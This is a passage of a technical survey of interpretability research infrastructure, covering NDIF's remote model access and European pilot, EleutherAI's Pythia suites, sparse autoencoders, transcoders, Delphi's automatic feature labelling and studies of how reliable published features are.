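The last test simulated between 1 and 100 people using NDIF at once. Each sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a single GPU. The median wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. At the time, NDIF ran requests one after another, but the team planned to combine several users' requests into one run. The simulated requests were very small. A real queue may include someone training a probe for 50 rounds, and everyone behind them would wait much longer.

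### The European pilot

The paper's tests used simulated users. A pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany was a better test of whether researchers want this kind of access. The university set up its own version of NDIF with the same open-source software. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The team gave 16 of 29 applicants, from seven European countries, free access to a server with eight RTX A6000 GPUs.

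Three models were available for most of that time, and together they used all eight GPUs. GPT-2 small used one, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output used two, and a 70-billion-parameter version used five. Models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs less than one gigabyte, took up a whole 48-gigabyte GPU.

Use grew slowly, then passed 700 requests on one day in the last week. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Slow downloads are a general weakness of remote access because activations take up so much space. Saving the residual stream at all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama for a million tokens would produce about 1.3 terabytes. Some participants wanted built-in support for training dictionaries on the server,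 which would have avoided such downloads.

Participants rated the system 4.2 out of 5 on average for how easy it was to learn and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. Everyone who answered wanted to keep their access. About half thought the system had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more. However, Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The percentages they report are consistent with just six respondents, and the people who ran the service also wrote the evaluation.

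How participants used the service is more informative than the ratings. They mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and used the 70-billion-parameter one only occasionally. When asked what to add, they often named compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, although some also wanted larger ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers study small models only because they lack access to large ones. The pilot lasted only six weeks, and participants may have been starting with small models before moving to larger ones. But it suggests that many researchers would keep choosing small models even if large ones were free.

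The Ansbach team also tried to run the software on a computing cluster at another German university, which had AMD GPUs instead of Nvidia ones. The software needed few changes for the AMD GPUs. The cluster's rules were a bigger problem, because they allowed machines to be used only for limited periods and prohibited Docker, which NDIF uses to install its components. Rules like these make it hard for a university to turn part of an existing cluster into a permanent service. Ansbach planned to keep its own server running for selected pilot users.

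### NDIF in 2026

NDIF is free to use. New users install nnsight and register for a key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*, which lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 among the hosted models. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older language model GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1. Users can have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints from partway through training. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to apply for early access to this "hot-swapping".

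Loading on demand is necessary because the hardware is limited. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service has one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The page lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which probably means that the first two are always loaded and the others load on request. At two bytes per parameter, the 405B model uses 810 of the H200 machine's roughly 1,130 gigabytes of memory, leaving too little for R1. The short set-up times in the speed tests apply only to models already loaded, so users of the largest models, for whom NDIF should be most valuable, may have to wait.

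The newest language model NDIF advertises, gpt-oss-20B, came out in August 2025, so the models on offer have started to fall behind the best open-weight ones. This is the problem NDIF set out to solve, though on-demand loading should help.

NDIF's pages differ on who may use it. *Get Started* says that all models are open for public use, while *The Fabric* limits the computing service to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The *Remote Execution* page in the guide to lmprobe, an independent tool for training probes, says that access is for US-based users only. Researchers elsewhere can use nnsight on their own hardware or set up a server, as Ansbach did.

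The restriction makes sense because the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the project. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern, with the stated goal of giving US researchers a view of the internal computations of large models. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF had committed about $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record in HigherGov's database of government awards. The GPUs are part of Delta, a supercomputing system at the University of Illinois that NSF also funds. *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF's 2026 progress report on its national programme for sharing AI resources, lists NDIF among the projects that use them.

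It is hard to tell how many people use the remote service. NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or nnsight, over 100 universities and laboratories, and over 1,200 members in its online community. But nnsight is also popular for experiments on a researcher's own machine, such as on a local copy of GPT-2, and these totals don't separate local from remote use.

The library has changed quickly. NDIF's *NNsight v0.5.14 Release Notes* (2026), from January, describe a better progress display for remote requests and improved support for vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly. By 23 November the library had reached version 0.8.4. The documentation in NDIF's *nnsight* explains that users now write their code in the order the model runs, and that each line receives the real activation once the model reaches that point. This simpler rule about order replaces the paper's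 rule against cycles. The documentation also includes instructions for AI coding agents such as Claude Code, so a researcher can describe an experiment and have an agent write it. People who don't want to use code can try some experiments in Workbench, NDIF's browser app.

Rapid development makes experiments harder to reproduce. The paper presents the saved graph as a way to store an experiment and run it again, but the library no longer works quite as the paper describes, and scripts from 2024 may need changes. Old experiments run only if NDIF keeps the service, the library and the models working together, whereas a weights file needs much less maintenance.

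NDIF can't provide access to closed models, but a company could use its design to let outsiders run experiments on a model without giving them the weights. The NDIF team promotes this arrangement in *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage commercial providers to adopt it.

### Llama Scope, a university release of finished autoencoders

Some university groups publish artifacts instead of providing remote access to models. For *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a team based at Fudan University in Shanghai trained 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with four in each of two sizes for every layer. Goodfire's release for the chat version of the same model covered one layer.

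Anyone can download Llama Scope, wherever they live, and their copy will keep working if Fudan's servers close. They can search for a concept immediately, while NDIF users start with raw activations and must find or train tools to interpret them. But Llama Scope covers only one fairly small model, and its users can study only the directions its developers found in training. NDIF users aren't limited to those directions, and they can switch to another model by changing a line of code.

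Researchers can also use NDIF with published autoencoders. NDIF hosts Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher could apply one of Fudan's autoencoders in a remote experiment, though there is little need to because an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single good GPU. Remote access would be more useful for Goodfire's DeepSeek R1 autoencoders, because few researchers can run R1 themselves. With R1 on NDIF, they could in principle run the autoencoders on their own text and test whether the latents do what Goodfire's example texts suggest.

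## EleutherAI publishes open models, autoencoders and explanation tools

EleutherAI publishes the final weights, training data and checkpoints for its own models. Meta released Llama's final weights without the training data or checkpoints, so a researcher who finds an odd latent in Llama usually can't find out how it arose. On its project page *Interpreting Across Time*, EleutherAI argues that most interpretability research treats a trained model as a static object, and that researchers should also study how the model changed during training. Knowing when an unwanted behaviour appeared and which text encouraged it might allow developers to prevent it in the next model.

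### Pythia

EleutherAI built the Pythia suite for this kind of research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe eight sizes of language model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version, all eight models saw the same text in the same order. Every training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and training took 143,000 steps:

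1,024 × 2,048 × 143,000 ≈ 300 billion tokens

Each model comes with 154 checkpoints. One is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step. EleutherAI also published the order of the training text, so a researcher can list exactly which text the model had been trained on at any checkpoint and which text came next.

One study in the paper needed both the checkpoints and the data. Earlier research had found that models answer questions better when the relevant terms are common in their training text, but it used models with few checkpoints or none. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia's checkpoints on trivia questions and simple sums, and counted how often the relevant names and numbers occurred in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to track frequency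 only after about step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly did not show the pattern at any point. The final weights of the 12-billion-parameter model would have been enough to find the correlation, but not to find how late in training it appeared.

A correlation doesn't show that frequency causes the accuracy, but Biderman and colleagues tested causation directly on a different question, gender bias. They took four Pythia models with 7% of their training left and finished training them on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On a test of matching pronouns to occupations, the retrained models chose the stereotyped answer less often, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text. Since nothing else in the data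 had changed, the pronoun replacement almost certainly caused these differences.

Other researchers have used the checkpoints to track mechanisms inside the models during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traced several circuits, including the one that identifies who received something in a sentence. Individual components of a circuit sometimes changed even late in training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A label for a single component may therefore be right for one checkpoint and wrong for the next, which a study of only the final weights would not show.

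Biderman and colleagues chose consistency over performance. For example, they used one layout for all eight model sizes, although researchers believed it hurt small models. Pythia still did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size. EleutherAI (2021) says in the suite's repository that Pythia inspired similar releases from other organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2.

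### Repeated runs and filtered data

A finding from one training run could be an accident of that run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) checked for this by training five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Every run had a different random seed, which set the model's starting weights and how the text was divided into batches. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints.

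Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy and gained abilities at similar points in training, but their individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new model's multiple-choice answers with the original model's on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two of the easier tests, agreement settled at about 0.5. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers on accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss. A researcher with only one of those two runs would have drawn the wrong conclusions about models of that size. EleutherAI has found that dictionaries also differ between seeds.

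The new runs changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so they can't show which of the two matters. EleutherAI has since added six runs of the 160-million-parameter model to its online collection *PolyPythias*. Three change only the order of the data, and three change only the starting weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is a suite of models with deliberately varied training data. The models have Pythia's architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained each on 550 billion tokens. One model's training text was unfiltered. For others, the team removed documents that might teach a model about biological weapons. A program first flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the team discarded all of these, about 8%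 of the main training documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the ones it labeled harmless.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They still lacked most knowledge of the missing subject after the team fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens about it, though they could use such information when the prompt included it. Goodfire's filter, by contrast, removed latents from a dictionary and left Llama's knowledge intact.

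O'Brien and colleagues released the models, data and code partly so that others could study how missing data changes a model's mechanisms. A researcher could run the same text through the filtered and unfiltered models and look for latents that exist only in the unfiltered ones. But the team deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so some of the differences will come from harmless biology text that the filter also removed.

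### The autoencoders

EleutherAI has also trained dictionaries for Pythia and for other developers' models. The collection *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compiled by dlouapre, lists sets of dictionaries from August 2024 for three Pythia sizes, with about 32,000 latents for the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models and about 65,000 for the 410-million-parameter model. The table lists the main autoencoders for larger models. A hookpoint is the place in the model whose activations the dictionary takes as input, such as the output of one layer's MLP.

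| Model | Latents | Hookpoints | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Residual stream | Sample of RedPajama |
| Llama 3 8B, second version | 131,072 | Residual stream | 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "32x" | 131,072 | MLPs of layers 23 and 29 | RedPajama v2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "64x" | 262,144 | Include the MLP of layer 23 and the residual stream at layer 29 | 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2 |
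| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65,536 | MLPs | 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu |

RedPajama and FineWeb-Edu are public text collections. "32x" means that the dictionary has 32 entries for every number in the activation. EleutherAI trained the 64x set with OpenAI's MultiTopK loss, so users can change the number of active latents after training. The last model in the table is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. It has less than 1/400 as many parameters as the R1 model that Goodfire worked on, so many more people can run it. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, an exploratory project from outside EleutherAI, used the autoencoder to look for reasoning features while the model solved school mathematics problems.

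### Training without storing activations

EleutherAI trains these dictionaries with its own library, sparsify, which runs the language model on a batch of text, passes the activations straight to the dictionary, updates the dictionary's weights and discards the activations. Google DeepMind instead stored activations on disk for the first Gemma Scope. For Llama 3 8B, each token's activation at one layer takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so storing activations for 8.5 billion tokens would take about 70 terabytes per layer, more disk space than most universities can spare.

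Sparsify makes more sense for training one good set of dictionaries than for comparing dozens of settings, because it doesn't store activations. A researcher who wants to try a different number of latents has to run the language model on all the text again, whereas with stored activations she would run it only once. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library's guide, mentions this drawback and lists caching as a feature EleutherAI would like to add.

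The library can also place the dictionaries for different layers on different GPUs, instead of copying them all to each one. The guide gives a command that trains an autoencoder for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on one machine with eight GPUs, using at most 48 gigabytes of memory per GPU. So a server like the one in Ansbach would be enough.

### Delphi labels and scores the latents

The features in a newly trained autoencoder have no labels. EleutherAI's Delphi library writes labels automatically and scores them. OpenAI did the same for GPT-2's neurons, but Delphi uses models that anyone can download.

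Delphi first runs text through the language model and its dictionary and saves which latents were active, on which tokens and how strongly. EleutherAI (2024) recommends using at least 10 million tokens in the guide it publishes with the code. Delphi then sets aside some of the text for scoring and shows the rest to an explainer model, by default a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. It marks the most active tokens with double angle brackets, where OpenAI's prompts used numbers. In an example from EleutherAI's 2024 post on the method, the brackets surround "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the explainer should describe the latent as responding to idioms.

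In detection scoring, a second model reads several passages and uses the label to decide which of them activate the latent. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with bracketed words and decides which passages are bracketed correctly. Some brackets surround the wrong words, such as "to find" instead of "over the moon". A vague label might pass detection because the whole passage gives clues. Fuzzing is meant to check whether the label picks out the right words.

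In the 2024 tests, each latent had 50 activating passages for detection and 20 others. A scorer that always said yes would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected) / 2

Always saying yes then scores 50%, the same as guessing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with scores from OpenAI's simulation method. That is reasonable agreement, but the two methods would still often disagree about individual labels.

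EleutherAI also found that labels improved when the explainer saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Labels based only on the strongest examples, as OpenAI's had been, were too narrow. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help and tended to make the labels vague.

The post reported problems with the scores. The scoring model largely failed to detect when the brackets were in the wrong place, which is what fuzzing is supposed to test. In another check, a model wrote ten new sentences to match each label, and for a significant fraction of labels the sentences did not activate the latent.

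Some latents are also hard to label from the text that activates them. One Pythia latent was active on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but it made "she", "her" and "herself" more likely as the next token. The label "promotes female pronouns" would describe it well but would probably fail both tests, because neither uses the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the paper about Delphi's methods, therefore adds a score based on how changing the latent affects the output.

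Delphi can now look for passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent, and show both kinds to the explainer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, go further by having an AI agent propose competing explanations and write prompts to test them. The agent's explanations were better than labels written in one attempt, both for Gemma 2 models and for neurons in weight-sparse transformers.

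### The cost of 1.5 million labels

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Delphi would cost about $1,300 using Llama 3.1 through a paid API, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000. Claude's explanations were somewhat better than Llama's, but probably not enough to justify paying six times as much for a first pass over a whole model.

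Most of the saving comes from scoring, because simulation needs a prediction for every token. In EleutherAI's test, simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens to evaluate five passages, while detection or fuzzing used about 725. The paper on Delphi's methods estimates that labelling all the latents in Gemma Scope would take tens of millions of explanations. At 2024 rates, ten million would have cost about $8,700 with Llama and $1.3 million with the earlier methods.

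A researcher can also avoid the API by running a model locally. EleutherAI ran a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single GPU, where each explanation took about three seconds. At that speed, 1.5 million explanations would take one GPU almost eight weeks, not counting scoring. But the researcher would not need a company's permission, and nobody could withdraw the scoring model halfway through the project.

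### Skip transcoders

EleutherAI has used these tools to argue for a different kind of dictionary. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, but it has trouble imitating parts of the MLP that are always at work. If 32 latents are active on a token, the output can vary in at most 32 directions, and even in the 160-million-parameter Pythia it is a vector of 768 numbers. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a second path:

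f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input and f(x) is the predicted output. W₁ is the encoder, W₂ is the dictionary, and W_skip is an ordinary matrix that applies to every input. Suppose an MLP always adds half of its input to the residual stream, and adds something extra for legal text. W_skip can learn to add the half, which leaves a latent free to represent the legal text. At the start of training, W₂ and W_skip are zero and b₂ is the MLP's average output, so the skip transcoder at first predicts that average for every input.

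Paulo and colleagues trained autoencoders and skip transcoders on the MLPs of four models, using about 8 billion tokens for each. They labelled and scored about 500 latents from each dictionary with Delphi. They also replaced the MLP's output with the dictionary's output and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The table gives the results with 32 active latents, listing the autoencoder's figure before the skip transcoder's.

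| Model | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Increase in prediction loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 / 79.4 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 / 79.6 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

The skip transcoder did better in every comparison. The team also trained a transcoder without the skip path on Pythia 160M. Its labels scored almost as well as the skip transcoder's (78.7% on detection), but it increased the prediction loss by 1.23%, more than the autoencoder did. So the labels improved mainly because a transcoder learns from the MLP's input, while the skip path mainly made the predictions more accurate.

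Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop training autoencoders on MLP outputs and train skip transcoders instead. The evidence is good but limited, because the largest model had about 2 billion parameters and the comparison didn't include autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Skip transcoders were no better at avoiding absorption, a fault in which a specific latent, such as one for "lion", keeps a general one, such as one for "starts with L", from activating.

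The scores also leave out W_skip, which carries part of the MLP's computation on every token but has no latents to label. The team left interpreting it to future work. If W_skip accounts for much of the MLP's computation, the labelled latents explain less of the MLP than their scores suggest.

### Anyone can check the work

The strongest argument for EleutherAI's way of publishing is that a sceptic can repeat the work from the beginning. To retrain a Pythia model, she can download the training text in its original order, the training code and the settings for each model size. EleutherAI says at least one other laboratory has verified every result in the Pythia paper. Delphi's repository keeps old versions of the code, with the scripts for its paper and the 2024 post, so later changes don't break the published experiments.

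Openness has also helped an outsider find a mistake. Pythia Paths, an independent website that audits the suite, reports that until February 2026 the download pages for the 14-million and 31-million-parameter models contained the wrong versions. EleutherAI's repository listed them as trained on the standard Pile, but they had been trained on the deduplicated one. Van der Wal and colleagues used both models as the original runs and compared them with new runs, which used different seeds and were trained on the standard Pile. Some of the differences they found at those two sizes may therefore come from the data instead of the seed. Pythia Paths could trace this because the published evaluation results record which version of each model the researchers tested.

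But few people can repeat the steps that need the most computing power. Filtering the data for *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or about 2,880 GPU-hours, before any language models were trained. Pythia Paths estimates that a laptop can handle a few checkpoints of the smallest models, while studies of every checkpoint and seed can need hundreds of gigabytes of storage. It also treats the ability to continue training exactly from a checkpoint as unproven until someone replays a training step and gets the same result.

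### Small models and unfinished releases

The models are small and getting old. The largest Pythia has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million because they lacked the computing power for more. O'Brien and colleagues didn't try to make their models match the best of the same size. Models like these are fine for studying how a circuit forms, but they are much less useful for studying the planning or deception that people worry about in frontier models, because researchers can only trace how a behaviour develops in a model capable of it.

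Documentation is also weak, especially for the autoencoders. The download page for the distilled R1 autoencoder has little beyond loading instructions, and the outside project that used it had to consult sparsify's guide for the training method. The page for the matching skip transcoders, *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*, lists the fraction of variance in the MLP's output left unexplained as 0.01 to 0.37. A user would want to know which layer's transcoder leaves over a third unexplained.

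Some releases were never finished. In July 2024 EleutherAI published its second set of autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, with only the layer 24 autoencoder fully trained. It described the others as early checkpoints that it would update as training continued, but in January 2025 the set's file history still ended on 16 July 2024. Someone who downloaded the whole set without reading the page could easily have mistaken a partly trained autoencoder for a finished one. EleutherAI also released the code for *features-across-time* (2023), a project on how features develop during training, with an apology for its sloppiness and a plan to clean it up. In 2026 a public index still listed the code's last update as April 2024.

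EleutherAI has maintained Pythia itself much better. When the team found inconsistencies in the original training runs, it retrained the entire suite and kept the old models available under a different name. It corrected the two mislabelled models almost three years after the suite came out, but the page for one of them, *Pythia-14M-deduped*, still says that no version trained on the standard Pile exists, although there is now one under the model's old name.

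The difference is probably due to how many people use each release and how few are available to maintain them. In July 2026 the 160-million-parameter Pythia had about 2.9 million recent downloads, while an earlier count for the 64x Llama autoencoders found eight downloads in a month. Three people wrote the skip transcoder paper, all funded by a grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Pythia's repository still listed two people for researchers to email if they needed certain training files, but one of them, Hailey Schoelkopf, had left for Anthropic.

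## Whether published features and explanations are accurate enough to build on

OpenAI, Goodfire and EleutherAI publish finished feature dictionaries or labels. NDIF instead gives researchers access to a running model, in which they have to find features themselves. Which approach helps researchers more depends partly on whether the published features and labels are accurate.

The argument for publishing finished dictionaries is that they save other researchers the work of training and labelling their own. Anyone can search Gemma Scope's labels for a topic such as medical advice, pick a handful of latents and test them the same afternoon. Researchers who download the same file also study the same latents, so one group can correct another's labels. A dictionary doesn't have to be complete or perfectly labelled to be useful, because users can check the few latents they need.

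The argument for access is that a ready-made dictionary may not suit the user's question. A researcher who knows what she is looking for can write some examples and train a probe on them, which requires activations but no dictionary. Unreliable labels could also be worse than none, because an auditor who searches them and finds nothing might be wrongly reassured.

### Two autoencoders trained on the same text

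If autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, two trained on the same data should find much the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this at EleutherAI by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights.

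An autoencoder's latents are in no particular order, so latent 12 in one may correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner in the other autoencoder and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

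They matched the latents twice, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is still much closer than chance, because two random directions with 768 numbers each rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

The two Pythia autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents, and autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with seven more Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine had no match in the other eight.

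The unmatched latents were not all junk. Shared latents had better explanations on average, as judged by EleutherAI's detection score, but many unmatched ones had good explanations too. Paulo and Belrose picked out some pairs to show the contrast, with detection scores in brackets:

| Cosine | Latent in the first autoencoder | Its partner in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer, often non-English words (0.56) |
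| 0.27 | Articles and other common words in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation and short linking words (0.46) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols (0.95) | Percent symbols (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

Someone with only the second autoencoder might have found no latent for the Supreme Court citations and wrongly concluded that Pythia doesn't represent them.

The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small GPT-2 dictionaries trained with that penalty. So some of the changes that made autoencoders better at rebuilding activations seem to have made their features less reproducible.

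Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, but some of the match probably came from the shared starting weights. DeepMind trained extra copies for some settings of Gemma Scope 2, so users can check for this effect there.

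A year later, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results. It estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the wording. Unstable latents from different runs also tended to occupy the same region of activation space, though they pointed in different directions within it.

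This is reassuring for people who use a dictionary's main latents, but less so for an auditor, because a hidden behaviour may well depend on something rare. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several runs and got more stable autoencoders that still explained as much of the variance. Publishers could do the same, or at least list a stability estimate beside each latent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data and argues that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features, so good reconstruction can't replace a stability check.

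### Simple methods beat autoencoders in AxBench

A latent that would not reappear if the autoencoder were retrained with another seed could still be useful for controlling a model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma Scope with much simpler ways of steering a model or detecting a concept. They took 500 concepts from the autoencoders' labels at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept they built a training set of 144 texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote half to express the concept, and the other half were ordinary replies from the Gemma model under test. Each text GPT-4o-mini wrote cost under $0.00006, so its texts for one concept cost less than a cent.

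One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, needs only those texts and the model's activations h:

w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

To steer, one adds a multiple of w to the activations. To detect the concept, one checks how far an activation points along w.

The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the reply. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), which Wu and colleagues combined as a harmonic mean:

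score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent, relevant reply that leaves out the concept scores 0, although the ordinary average of its three scores (0, 2 and 2) is 1.33. Gibberish about the right concept also scores 0. But the judge did not score factual accuracy separately, so a reply that was fluent and in character but wrong about Andromeda, like the ones in Goodfire's pirate test, could still have scored well.

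Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. The autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means on both tests, and Wu and colleagues called them "not competitive". Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns one direction per concept from the labelled texts, and it did well on both tests.

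These results favour access to a model's activations over finished dictionaries. Anyone who can record activations can calculate a difference in means for a concept they can name, and it will probably be a better detector than a feature found by searching a dictionary.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the autoencoders, though. The other methods had labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoder had only a latent and a label that might be wrong. If a latent is labelled "baseball" but really represents stadiums, using it to steer toward baseball will fail even if the latent is good. AxBench also starts from a list of concepts, so it can't measure the main advantage of a dictionary, which is that it may contain something nobody thought to look for.

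Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made Gemma Scope, had disappointing results in 2025 when it used autoencoders for probing and other practical tasks. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AI safety, with experiments to measure progress. The team released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, so it evidently still thought others would find the dictionaries useful.

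### Better labels recovered much of the gap

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to find out how much of the poor AxBench result came from the labels. They kept Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B but made new labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball".

For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They then selected the best-matching pairs of latents and tags, up to 50 per forum, ignoring tags with too few posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. Finally, they steered with each latent at a strength chosen for that latent and scored the replies the same way as AxBench.

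With labels from several of the forums, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but worse than prompting. Most of the gap with prompting also disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the reply. Their filter for latents that affect the output made little difference, so matching latents to the text that activated them was a decent guide to what the latents caused. This is more hopeful than Huang and colleagues' result for OpenAI's neuron explanations.

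Only part of the improvement came from the labels, since the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. The new labels were simpler, which also helped prompting. A few hundred good matches from a dictionary of 131,000 latents show that it contains good latents, but not that a typical latent is good.

Jørgensen and Hansen think steering with latents is "*controlled* damage" and not much use in a product. They recommend it for checking labels, because a label that predicts the effect of an intervention is unlikely to reflect only quirks of the text used to write it.

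For most forums, the whole experiment took less than a day on one H100 machine, so outsiders can fix bad labels if the maker has published the weights. They could not have done this for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, because OpenAI gave the public only a viewer.

### The return to neurons

Two people who train dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds may get different latents, but everyone who downloads the model gets the same neurons. Neurons still need explanations, and OpenAI's 2023 explanations were mostly poor.

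In a November 2026 study, Goodfire used research agents to write better neuron explanations for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues argue that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. They traced which parts of the network drive a neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's activity into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

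Goodfire then gave the descriptions to a judge model, which distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, Goodfire switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

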